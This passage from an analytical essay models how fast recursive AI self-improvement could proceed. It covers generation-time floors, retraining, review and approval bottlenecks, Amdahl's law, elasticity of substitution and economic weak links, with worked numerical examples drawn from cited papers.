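Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops take decades, such as designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, while others take seconds. An AI agent can quickly rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, but the gains would probably soon run out if the underlying model never changed. A fixed period of human checking would also set a minimum generation time.

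If each generation multiplies capability by about the same factor, an explosion might have four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of it, generation times fall, and growth becomes super-exponential.
3. Generation times reach their floor, and growth is exponential again, but at a machine pace.
4. Improvements run out, and capability levels off.

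Suppose each generation doubles A. The first takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, down to a floor of three months. Without the floor, A would become infinite after ten years. The floor ends the acceleration after 14 generations, or about 7.7 years, by which time A has risen 16,000-fold. After that A grows 16-fold a year, compared with twofold at the start. A model in which A becomes infinite would describe the first seven years well but then greatly overestimate A.

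The levelling off could come long before AI reaches any ultimate limit of intelligence. Ord's possible causes include reaching the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, and gaps in the training data. The earlier phases could still be fast. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

### What measurements can and cannot settle

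Ord warns that returns measured over a finite period cannot prove or rule out a singularity, because the conditions for one concern the whole infinite sequence. In the illustration above, the records with and without the floor are identical for more than seven years. Rising growth rates are not enough to prove a singularity either. If a capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential but would not produce a singularity.

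A measured feedback exponent above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, but Ord would also want to know how the exponent is changing and how much further generation times can fall. Near the threshold, small differences determine whether an explosion happens, and measurements of AI capability are too rough to detect them.

World population once appeared to follow a singular curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, recounts that several researchers reported a good fit to the historical record. However, population has departed from the curve since 1970.

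Sandberg nevertheless defends singular models, arguing that people should judge them by how well they fit the past and present, and treat the infinity as a sign that some omitted factor will take over. Theories of gravity contain infinities too, and physicists still use them. This is a fair defence of using such a model during the accelerating phase. But we can't tell from a good fit to past data when the omitted factor will begin to matter, and that date may be the most important thing to know for AI policy.

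Whether growth is super-exponential also depends on how capability is measured. Growth can be super-exponential in a measure A but not in log(A). Taking the logarithm does not change whether growth is singular, because if A passes every finite level before some date, so does log(A).

That agreement fails when one of the scales has a maximum. Ord compares a system's success rate with how long it works between failures. Suppose the success rate rises by one percentage point a month, from 90% to 100%. The average number of tasks per failure is 10 at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinite after ten.

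METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Even infinite effective compute might not make AI good at work that no program can score. Some measures could therefore actually reach infinity without anything physically impossible happening.

### Training time as a floor

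In a software loop, training time is an obvious candidate for the minimum time per generation. The most capable models have taken months to train, and if every generation needed that much training time, better AI researchers could not shorten the cycle by much.

Eth and Davidson reply that developers choose how long to train. Suppose a training run takes two months, and better algorithms then make training 30 times as efficient. The developer could use a factor of three to finish in 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. Fast progress would give developers more reason to shorten training, since a model that took months to train might be out of date on release. Some improvements, such as better prompts and scaffolds, need no new training run.

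If developers could make each training run a third as long as the last, the runs would take 60 days, 20 days, a little under seven days and so on, for a total of 90 days. That would meet the Zeno condition. But each round, though shorter than the last, would have to produce another 30-fold gain in efficiency, or the models would improve by less. Ord expects developers to reach a training time they cannot shorten further.

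Forethought's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration of AI progress. Its central assumption is that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company must also halve the training time, which requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer. The effect is larger in extreme scenarios where one doubling of software would be enough without retraining, because retraining raises the number to two.

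Retraining causes a much larger delay in another of the note's simulations. This one begins just after a company has trained an AI that can do all AI research. At that point, software would double in about five weeks if the amount of AI labour stayed the same. Without retraining, the simulated software level becomes infinite after about five months. Retraining extends this to about 16 months if the initial training run lasted 100 days, or about ten months if it lasted 30 days.

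The 20% estimate is lower because it assumes that companies have already been shortening their training runs as progress sped up. The simulation better fits a sudden jump to full automation. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already become shorter or improvements that need no retraining are large.

Neither calculation sets a minimum length for a training run. The 20% estimate assumes that developers can always use a twofold gain in training efficiency to halve the training time, and the simulation has the company retrain its AI continuously instead of in separate runs. Both are good evidence that a three-month training run would not by itself prevent acceleration. They do not show how short a useful run can become, which, by Ord's theorem, determines whether growth could be singular.

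### Breakthroughs, losses and delays

The speed of AI improvement depends on how much each round contributes as well as how long it takes. In a toy model, an AI system makes breakthroughs at a rate proportional to its intelligence, and its intelligence depends on the total number of breakthroughs so far. If intelligence is proportional to that total, it grows exponentially. If it is proportional to the square root of the total, it grows linearly. Any other fixed power below 1 also gives slower than exponential growth, so an intelligence explosion seems to require research without diminishing returns.

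But this conclusion depends on how much each breakthrough adds. If each one makes AI 10% more intelligent, instead of adding a fixed or shrinking amount, the same model has a singularity. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) applies this reasoning to computers. If an algorithm halves the calculations needed for a task and a circuit design fits twice as many components on a chip, their benefits multiply. If computing speed grows exponentially with knowledge, and computers produce the knowledge, both become infinite at a finite date.

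Moravec thought this was too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. His model still produced a singularity when speed grew only as the square of knowledge, but not when speed was proportional to knowledge. Adding people who produced knowledge at a steady rate did not remove the singularity, because the computers in the model never had to wait for them.

Neither model includes a delay. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds one and also allows for improvements that never reach the next system. Whether an improvement leads to larger or smaller ones depends on a reproduction number, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

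R = gain × surviving share / hardening

The gain is how strongly better AI raises later research productivity. The surviving share is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, review, training and release. Hardening is how quickly research becomes less productive as capability rises. Improvements grow from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

In the growth equation, the gain corresponds to λ and hardening to β, so R is the returns to research (λ/β) multiplied by the share of the gain that survives. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the returns are 1.2, and growth accelerates if all of the gain survives. If only 80% survives, R is 0.96 and each improvement has a weaker effect than the last.

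The delay does not appear in the formula for R, so a slow loop can still amplify improvements, but the delay limits how fast it does so. The effect of an improvement can grow by a factor of at most R per cycle. With an R of 1.5 and a six-month delay, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers or chips the company adds.

Burtsev also assumes that hardening increases as AI approaches the limit of its current methods. R then falls below 1 and the amplification ends, unless a new method moves the limit. The table gives results from simulations that differ only in the strength of the gain, and all those with feedback use a half-year delay. Burtsev places general AI, meaning broad competence across many tasks, halfway to the limit and superintelligence 80% of the way there.

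| Gain | Years to general AI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Burtsev set the 24-year baseline to fall broadly within the range of recent expert surveys and chose the gains to show different kinds of behaviour, so these results are not forecasts. With a gain of 0.5, R never exceeds 1, but feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. With a gain of 15, AI goes from general competence to superintelligence in less than the half-year delay, so the research that produces superintelligence relies on systems from before general AI. A fixed delay can therefore rule out a singularity and still leave people very little time to react.

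A shorter delay does not guarantee a faster transition either. In another set of simulations, three laboratories with a delay of 0.3 years shared few of their improvements and took 6.1 years to get from general AI to superintelligence. Three organisations with a delay of 0.5 years shared much more and took 2.8 years, even though none had an R above 1 on its own at the start.

Burtsev points out that the surviving share may fall as AI systems produce more work, because human review and experiments have limited capacity. A company's R could then start above 1 and drop below it because the AI systems proposed more changes than staff could check.

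## What a fixed human step does to growth

People can limit the improvement loop in at least three ways, each with a different effect on growth. They can spend a fixed time on every generation, approve only a certain number of changes a year, or take longer over each change as AI systems become harder to check.

An invented example lets us compare them. Each generation doubles AI capability, A, which starts at 1. The machine work takes 10 months in the first generation, and that time halves with each later generation. With no people involved, the generations take 10, 5, 2.5 months and so on, so infinitely many fit into 20 months. A growth equation with a feedback exponent of 2 passes through the same points, so the feedback is far stronger than in the earlier case with m = 1.1. Calculations using this example illustrate how a ceiling works and are not estimates of real AI progress.

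### Fixed human time in every generation

Suppose people also spend two months on each generation, choosing its goals and checking the result, and nothing can shorten those two months.

| Generation | Machine work (months) | Machine and human work (months) | Finished without human work (month) | Finished with human work (month) | Speed-up since the first generation, with human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
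| 1 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 19 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 17.5 | 23.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 18.75 | 26.75 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 2.625 | 19.4 | 29.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 2.02 | 19.98 | 39.98 | 5.9 |

With the fixed human step, five generations take about 29 months instead of 19. Human work takes up 17% of the time in the first generation and 76% in the fifth, although the amount of work is the same in both.

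Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the speed-up in the last column:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part now is. Machine work took 10 of the first 12 months, so f is 10/12. By the fifth generation, s is 16 and the overall speed-up is 4.6. The overall speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − f), which is 6, however large s becomes.

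The limit is much lower when machines do less of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the law to hardware design. If writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time and AI makes that step 20 times as fast, the whole process becomes only 1.235 times as fast. Even instant writing would make it only 1.25 times as fast.

Real projects also do some steps at the same time. If people could check one generation while machines built the next, each generation would take as long as the slower of the two steps: 10, 5, 2.5, 2 and 2 months. The first three would arrive as early as they would with no human work. From the fourth onwards, human checking would set the pace, and faster machines would not shorten the time per generation. With this overlap, however, each new generation would start from a model that nobody had finished checking.

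Ord's theorem on generation times implies that a two-month minimum rules out a singularity, with or without overlap. Growth settles at six doublings a year, or 64-fold. As Ord notes, growth would become linear if each generation added a fixed amount instead of doubling. Shortening the human step from two months to one would bring the first generation forward by only a month, but it would eventually raise growth from 64-fold to about 4,000-fold a year.

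### A fixed number of approvals a year

A company might instead let generations run at any speed but require a person to approve every change. Suppose the loop at first produces 60 worthwhile changes a year, each raising A by 1%. The number of proposals rises in proportion to A, and reviewers can approve 240 a year.

The ceiling has no effect until proposals reach 240 a year, which happens when A reaches 4. Without a ceiling, A after t months is 20 / (20 − t), so it reaches 4 after 15 months. From then on, the company can make only 240 improvements a year, each of 1%, which together multiply A by about 11 annually. Growth is then exponential, and its percentage rate no longer rises.

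If each change instead adds a fixed amount to A, such as 0.01 (1% of the starting level), proposals must rise with the square of A to sustain the same early growth. They reach 240 a year in month 10, when A is 2. After that, 240 changes a year raise A by 2.4 a year, so growth is linear.

When changes add a fixed percentage, a simple formula gives the crossover for any feedback exponent above 1. If the model without a ceiling reaches infinity at time T, and reviewers can handle c times the initial number of proposals, then:

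time of crossover = T × (1 − 1/c)

This is because the growth rate in such a model rises in proportion to 1 / (1 − t/T). In the example, T is 20 months and c is 4, which again gives month 15. With ten times as many reviewers, the crossover would come in month 19.5, only four and a half months later.

The formula gives the date of the crossover, but the level of A at that date depends heavily on m. In the earlier case with m = 1.1, A reaches infinity in the model after about seven and a half years. Reviewers with the same fourfold spare capacity would become a bottleneck after 5.6 years, when A would be about a million times its starting level. Weaker feedback can therefore let capability rise much further before human approval limits it.

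A ceiling of this kind is easy to miss in advance. In the example, reviewers are busy a quarter of the time at the start, a third in month 5 and half in month 10. In month 12, three months before the limit, the growth record still looks exactly as it would with no ceiling. Self-amplifying growth may also be hard to recognize early, since Burtsev finds that a loop can already be amplifying its own improvements while its progress still looks like ordinary acceleration.

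The load on reviewers would be a better warning sign. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If each line still took as long to review, a team that had eight times the review capacity it needed in 2024 would have been using all of it by then. Anthropic also reports that its staff now have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue.

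After the crossover, more computing power mainly lengthens the queue. By month 24 of the example, the AI systems propose about 1,440 changes a year, but people still approve 240. Cunningham and colleagues argue more generally that extra computing power for AI agents is worth less to research when human labour does not keep up.

### When unapproved work goes ahead

The example assumes that the other 1,200 changes wait. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) models a workplace where work grows faster than people can check it, and calculates the share that gets checked. If software can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, the share is 20% + 80% × 0.5, or 60%. If the volume of work doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 40%. If software can do all the checking, the share stays at 100%.

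A shortage of reviewers can limit AI progress if work waits for review, but not if people respond by checking less. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect strong pressure to check less. They argue that the cost of automating a task is falling exponentially while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time, so a growing amount of work will be cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm that uses this work unchecked keeps the profit, while other people bear much of the risk.

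That argument is about the whole economy, but an AI developer in a race would face a similar temptation. The growth calculations here apply only while the developer resists it.

### Checking that gets harder

The time needed to check a change may also rise as AI improves. A more capable system can propose changes that fewer people understand, and errors may be harder to find. Liu and colleagues list rising validation costs as one possible limit on long-term growth.

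Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) identify another reason in *NOVA*. They model a loop in which an AI system proposes discoveries, a checker accepts or rejects them, and the system trains on the accepted ones. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, a smaller share of its proposals are genuine new ones, so mistakenly accepted proposals make up more of what it trains on, even if the checker's error rate stays the same.

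Suppose a checker accepts every genuine discovery and wrongly accepts 1% of bad proposals. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are genuine, it accepts those 100 and nine bad ones. If only one is genuine, it accepts that one and about ten bad ones. To restore the original ratio of genuine to bad acceptances, the checker would have to cut its error rate more than a hundredfold. Human reviewers would probably have to spend more time on each proposal or let more errors into the next generation.

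If checking time rises in proportion to A, reviewers can approve only 240/A changes a year. If each change adds 1% to A, this limit takes effect when A reaches 2, in month 10 instead of month 15. From then on, growth is linear instead of exponential, because the drop in approvals exactly offsets the growing size of each 1% gain. If each change instead adds a fixed 0.01 to A, the limit takes effect in month 7, and A then grows roughly with the square root of time.

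| Human limit | When it starts to slow growth | A after 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months | After 60 months | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 2.5 | infinite | infinite | infinite | singular, at month 20 |
| Two months of work per generation | from the start | 2 | 8 | 256 | about 1 million | exponential, 64-fold a year |
| 240 approvals a year, each adding 1% | month 15 | 2.5 | 24 | about 260 | about 30,000 | exponential, about 11-fold a year |
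| 240 approvals a year, each adding 0.01 | month 10 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 12 | linear |
| 240/A approvals a year, each adding 1% | month 10 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 12 | linear |
| 240/A approvals a year, each adding 0.01 | month 7 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.9 | square root of time |

The two-month step slows growth from the start, but after five years it has allowed far more progress than any of the limits on approvals, because each generation still doubles A no matter how many individual changes that takes. Requiring people to approve each new model could therefore restrict progress much less than requiring them to approve each change, even if both rules look strict at first.

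Harder checking can also be treated as a change in the feedback exponent. If checking time rises as A to the power h, and each approved change adds a fixed percentage, growth after the crossover follows the growth equation with an exponent of 1 − h. This exponent is below 1 for any h above zero, however strong the feedback was before. Jones's law has the same form when the number of researchers is constant, with β in place of h. A loop that has to wait for human approval grows as if its research workforce were again fixed in size.

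The number of qualified reviewers could also fall. Both Gan and Catalini et al. point out that people learn to judge work partly by doing it, so automating junior jobs may leave fewer experts later. In Gan's model, the number of senior reviewers does not fall until the missing juniors would have become senior. Gan has not tested this prediction, and even if it is right, the effect would probably come too late to matter much for an acceleration that lasts only a few years.

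### Getting more from each approval

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. In 1988, the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with faster machines often take on larger problems. An AI company could do the same. Once machines can do the original 10 months of research in under three weeks, the company could run them for two months and fit more than three times as much research into the generation, while the human work would still take only two months.

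This can greatly speed up growth, but it does not bring back the singularity. If each two-month generation quadrupled A instead of doubling it, growth would rise from 64-fold to about 4,000-fold a year. If the gain kept growing with each generation, growth would again be faster than any exponential.

Larger changes help under an approval limit too. If each of the 240 approved changes added 2% instead of 1%, A would grow about 116-fold a year instead of 11-fold. But if a change that is twice as large also takes twice as long to check, reviewers can approve only half as many, and A still grows about 11-fold. Combining changes into larger ones allows faster growth only when checking time rises more slowly than the benefit.

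A company could also use AI to decide which proposals people see. Suppose the benefits of proposed changes average 1% and follow an exponential distribution, in which most are small and a few are large. If an AI system could rank ten times as many proposals as people can approve, and passed on the best tenth, the average approved change would add 3.3%. With a hundred times as many proposals, it would add 5.6%.

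Because the number of proposals rises with A, growth would then have the form A × (1 + log A). Like Ord's A × log(A), this is far faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. In the example, A would reach about 600 by month 24, compared with 24 if reviewers picked proposals at random. This assumes that exceptionally good ideas do not run out and that AI can tell which ideas are good. If it can, it has already taken over much of the human judgement behind the ceiling.

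### Speed limits that still allow fast growth

A government or company might want to know what kind of limit would be enough to prevent a singularity. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give a condition. Let a(I) be the fastest growth that the controls allow when capability is at level I. Capability cannot become infinite at a finite date if:

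∫ dI / a(I), taken from the starting level to infinity, is infinite

This is the integral for the time to reach infinity, with the speed limit in place of the actual growth rate. If growth at the speed limit cannot reach infinity in finite time, slower growth cannot either. Jafari and colleagues consider controls including caps on electrical power, limits on computing jobs, and evaluation gates, which hold back further development until a system has passed its tests.

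A rule that capability may rise by at most 10% a month meets the condition, and so does a rule that allows it to double every month. The first lets capability roughly triple each year, while the second lets it rise about 4,000-fold. A limit that rose in proportion to I to the power 1.1 would fail, even if it were very strict at first. The condition is therefore useful for testing whether a rule excludes infinite growth, but not whether people could cope with the growth that remains. It also depends on a measure of capability, so a limit based on benchmarks would not restrain abilities that the benchmarks miss.

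Progress in the example also speeds up a lot before reaching its ceiling. It eventually becomes six times as fast as in the first generation with two months of human work per generation, and four times as fast as at the start with 240 approvals of 1% each. Ord argues that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, because AI capabilities might advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond.

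Ord also warns that larger jumps between models would give society less chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power. This is a particular problem if the limit applies only to the number of generations or approvals, because the obvious way to keep growing is then to make each step larger. People would also have more to check at each step.

### The novelty bottleneck

The examples so far assume a human step, and Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a reason why one might exist. Liang treats a task as a series of decisions, some routine and some novel. A decision is novel if the AI cannot reliably predict what the person wants. People have to specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces that AI can handle. The model rests on five assumptions, and Liang describes what would happen if each failed.

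| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The decisions are roughly independent | One instruction could settle many decisions, so people would have less to specify |
| A constant share of decisions is novel and the rest are routine | Partly predictable decisions would need human input some of the time, so total effort would still rise with the size of the task |
| People must inspect an amount of output that rises with the size of the task | Automated tests or formal proofs could replace much of the inspection |
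| People know what they want and supply the goals | An AI with goals of its own would need no instructions, which is outside the model |
| AI does not learn during the task | The novel share could fall as work proceeds, so human effort might rise only with the logarithm of task size |

Under these assumptions, a task twice as large takes twice as much human effort. Liang acknowledges that this follows almost directly from the assumptions. Less obviously, human effort either stays proportional to task size or, if AI can handle everything, stops rising with it at all. There are no intermediate cases, such as effort that rises with the square root of task size. Better AI reduces the effort per decision but does not change the proportionality.

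In Liang's simulations, when 30% of decisions were novel, replacing a weaker AI with a stronger one cut the human effort per 1,000 decisions from about 840 units to 360. The stronger AI made fewer errors, caught most of those it made and needed less checking. Specifying the novel decisions took 300 of the remaining 360 units.

Liang's result does not by itself set a fixed ceiling on AI progress, because it describes how effort rises with task size for a given AI, whereas an intelligence explosion depends on how effort changes from one generation of AI to the next. If each generation involves the same number of decisions and the effort per decision keeps falling, the human step keeps getting shorter. It stops getting shorter only if the novel share stops shrinking. A constant novel share is therefore the most important assumption, and Liang's simulations cannot test it because it is one of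 their inputs.

Similarly, Liang's assumptions about reliability don't support the conclusion that the need for human checks falls only slowly as AI improves. If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time, so people have to step in regularly. To keep the chance of success between checks at about 80%, they must check every 22 steps. But if reliability rises to 99.9% per step, the same formula requires a check only every 223 steps. Liang also says that each such tenfold cut in errors takes roughly equal engineering effort, which would make the number of checks fall exponentially with effort.

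Having to coordinate limits how much hiring more people would help. In Liang's model of a team, every pair of people has to coordinate, and faster AI gives each pair more output to combine. For a task of 5,000 decisions, the fastest team without AI has 100 members. With AI that makes each person ten times as productive, the fastest team has 18, and the project takes 55% as long, instead of the 10% that the productivity gain alone would give. Liang's coordination figures are illustrative, but the example gives a reason to doubt that a company could raise a limit on approvals simply by adding reviewers.

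By Amdahl's law, if 10% of research consists of novel insights that people have to produce one after another, and AI makes the other 90% instant, research becomes ten times as fast. Small differences in the human share have large effects. Anthropic describes setting the direction of research as a "single-digit fraction" of the work, which would limit the speed-up to 11-fold at 9% and 100-fold at 1%.

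### If AI supplies the judgement

Liang expects developing new AI architectures and training methods to be almost entirely novel work, and argues that extra copies of an AI would not help much because each insight builds on the last. But Liang accepts that an AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could fit a year of these successive insights into a few days. The novelty bottleneck therefore limits progress to a human pace only while people have to supply the insights.

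There are early signs that AI can supply some of them. In Anthropic's test on researchers' wrong turns, the best model's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The test covers only human mistakes, but it shows improvement in an ability we assume AI will lack when we treat the ceiling as fixed.

Anthropic also argues that AI research rarely depends on great insights. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's leading models, arrive years apart. Most progress between them comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, little ordinary research may require new ideas, and AI could speed up most of the work even without good judgement. The argument is weaker for a long explosion, which might exhaust the current approach and need another idea as important as the Transformer.

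Checking the results of open-ended research may be harder to hand over to AI than proposing the next step. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds that self-improvement works best when something outside the model can verify the result. It concludes that people remain the last resort for judging open-ended research, and suggests watching for AI that can judge it reliably. The arrival of such AI would test the ceiling on growth more directly than another rise in benchmark scores.

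A growth model can let the human role shrink gradually. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. With a fixed number of human researchers, even unlimited AI labour could achieve only a limited amount of research, but this limit rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks. Under the paper's assumption about how easily one kind of task can substitute for the other, halving the share that only people can do raises the limit about sixfold.

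## When human labour or computing power runs short

People may do part of AI research as well as approve it, for example by choosing which questions to study. Both human and AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. An AI company therefore combines human labour, AI labour and experimental compute. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but they do not add people or chips. How much this speeds up research depends on how well AI labour can replace human labour and experimental compute.

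### How easily one input replaces another

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). Suppose AI labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to human labour, and a company wants to do the same research at the lowest cost. If σ is 2, the company raises its ratio of AI labour to human labour by 2%. If σ is 0.5, it raises the ratio by only 0.5%, because it still needs people for most of what they do.

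The usual formula keeps σ the same however much of each input the company uses, so economists call it the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

research effort = (w × AI labour^ρ + (1 − w) × human labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Research effort replaces L in Jones's law, and w is the weight of AI labour. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when AI labour grows and human labour stays fixed. Both kinds of labour start at 1 and have equal weights.

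| Elasticity (σ) | 100 times the AI labour | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 | infinite |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | infinite |
| 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is above 1, AI labour replaces people easily. At 1, the formula takes the Cobb-Douglas form, AI labour^w × human labour^(1−w), and effort still rises without limit, but more slowly. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed human staff caps research effort. Near zero, the company needs the inputs in fixed proportions, and extra AI labour adds nothing.

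The rows for 1 and 0.83 are still fairly close after a hundredfold increase in AI labour, although only the 0.83 row has a ceiling. A company could therefore benefit from more AI labour for years without learning whether its own gains have a ceiling.

### When the human staff stays the same size

In the Cobb–Douglas case, let a be the weight of AI labour. AI labour rises in proportion to A, so research effort rises as A^a, and Jones's law gives a feedback exponent of:

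m = 1 + aλ − β

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, growth accelerates only if a is above about 0.83. At a = 1, m is 1.1 and A reaches infinity after about 15 times the first doubling time, as before. At a = 0.9, m is 1.04 and this takes about 37 times the first doubling time. At a = 0.5, m is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

Growth is slower still if σ is below 1. Once AI labour is plentiful, the fixed human staff caps research effort, and A grows at a rate of k × A^0.5. In the long run, A is proportional to the square of time. If the first doubling takes six months, A reaches about 26 times its starting value after five years and 86 times after ten.

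By contrast, A grew about 11-fold every year in the earlier example with 240 approvals a year. That limit restricted how many improvements were approved, but each one still added 1% because AI labour kept growing and could do the extra work as ideas got harder to find. When human labour limits the research effort itself, nothing offsets the growing difficulty, so each year of research brings a smaller percentage gain than the last.

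### Why the last 1% of tasks matters

Companies need people for particular tasks, and AI can take over some of those tasks before others. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models research as a large set of tasks, with people doing each one until machines can.

If the tasks combine in Cobb–Douglas form, a is the share of tasks that AI does, and automating five sixths of them would be enough to make the software loop accelerate. The threshold can be lower for a whole economy, because higher output pays for more machines. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, growth becomes infinite at a finite date with only half the tasks automated in both research and the production of goods, provided that a 1% improvement in technology raises output by more than 0.5%.

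Aghion and colleagues nevertheless thought it more natural to treat tasks as complements. If σ were above 1, researchers would not be essential, and accumulating machines could produce explosive growth without further automation.

When research tasks are complements, automating 99% of them is very different from automating all of them. Suppose research consists of 100 equally important tasks, all strictly necessary, and people divide their time equally among them. If AI takes over 99 of the tasks and can do as much of each as anyone wants, the whole staff can move to the last one. That task then gets 100 times as much attention, so research effort rises 100-fold but no further.

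With λ = 0.6, progress becomes about 16 times as fast. If the next doubling of A would have taken two years with people alone, it now takes a month and a half. But each later doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, because ideas get harder to find and research effort has stopped rising. The first eight doublings take about 4.6 years, and the ninth takes about two years.

If AI took over the last task too, and progress started at the same pace, the first eight doublings would take less than ten months, and the model would reach infinity within two years. If tasks were somewhat easier to substitute for each other (σ = 0.5), automating 99% of them could raise research effort 10,000-fold instead of 100-fold, but there would still be a ceiling.

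Aghion and colleagues also found an intermediate case, in which AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. A fixed number of people then concentrate on ever fewer tasks, and growth can be exponential. If every task is strictly necessary, halving the share of tasks left to people each year has the same effect as doubling the research staff each year, so growth in A again settles at 1.2 doublings a year.

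Human research might also become less profitable. In another of their models, machines do the first step of each innovation, people do the second, and each innovation replaces the last. If AI makes the first step very fast, a new product soon loses its market to the next one, so companies have less reason to pay for the human step, and growth could slow.

### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix.

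Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, looked for the effect in American economic history. They estimated that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, private businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Improving the machines for already automated tasks would have helped much less than automating new ones, because the tasks still done by people would have held back output. The estimate depends on what ChatGPT's research tool told them about which tasks industries had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

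They then simulated an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once AI has automated the last weak links.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously each camp takes such bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario the author found in Jones and Tonetti's paper. Bayesian Investor's forecast is higher because it assumes automation may come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow.

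AI research may also have fewer weak links than the whole economy, which includes work such as nursing and construction. An AI company can deal with the remaining research tasks in three ways.

A company that runs short of human labour can automate the tasks people do, as has happened with many tasks that once seemed to need a person. It can also reorganise the work so that people do only the part that AI cannot. Jones and Tonetti give the example of tilling soil, a task that has stayed the same while the method changed from hand labour to an ox and plough, and then to a satellite-guided tractor. Or the company can skip the task. If researchers must write a justification for each experiment, and running the experiment becomes cheaper than reading the justification, a company might drop the requirement.

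Skipping a task is the least reassuring response to a shortage of human labour or computing power, because a task can be worth keeping even if growth doesn't depend on it. For example, a company can often drop a safety review without slowing research.

### Can the human share shrink fast enough?

Tadepalli shows how AI progress could keep accelerating even if AI never does quite every research task. AI labour must become more efficient quickly enough, so that the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already do. The share of tasks that only people can do must also shrink quickly enough to keep human labour from becoming the limit. Progress on one cannot make up for too little progress on the other.

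Efficiency passes the test if λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and AI labour rises in proportion to A, because the returns to research are then 1.2. At Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, the human share must also shrink by at least 20% each time A doubles. If every task were strictly necessary, that share would have to shrink by about 44%.

Tadepalli estimated both kinds of progress from recent data. For the human share, he combined the growth in METR's time horizon with the mix of task lengths in METR's tests, and calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After excluding horizon growth that came from more computing power, he estimated returns of 3.45, well above the required 1. For efficiency, he compared how fast the computing power needed for a given result had fallen with how fast research staff had grown, and estimated returns of 1.07.

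Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations use noisy historical data. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it was in 80% of the simulations. Estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by up to a factor of ten, and knowing that rate alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model.

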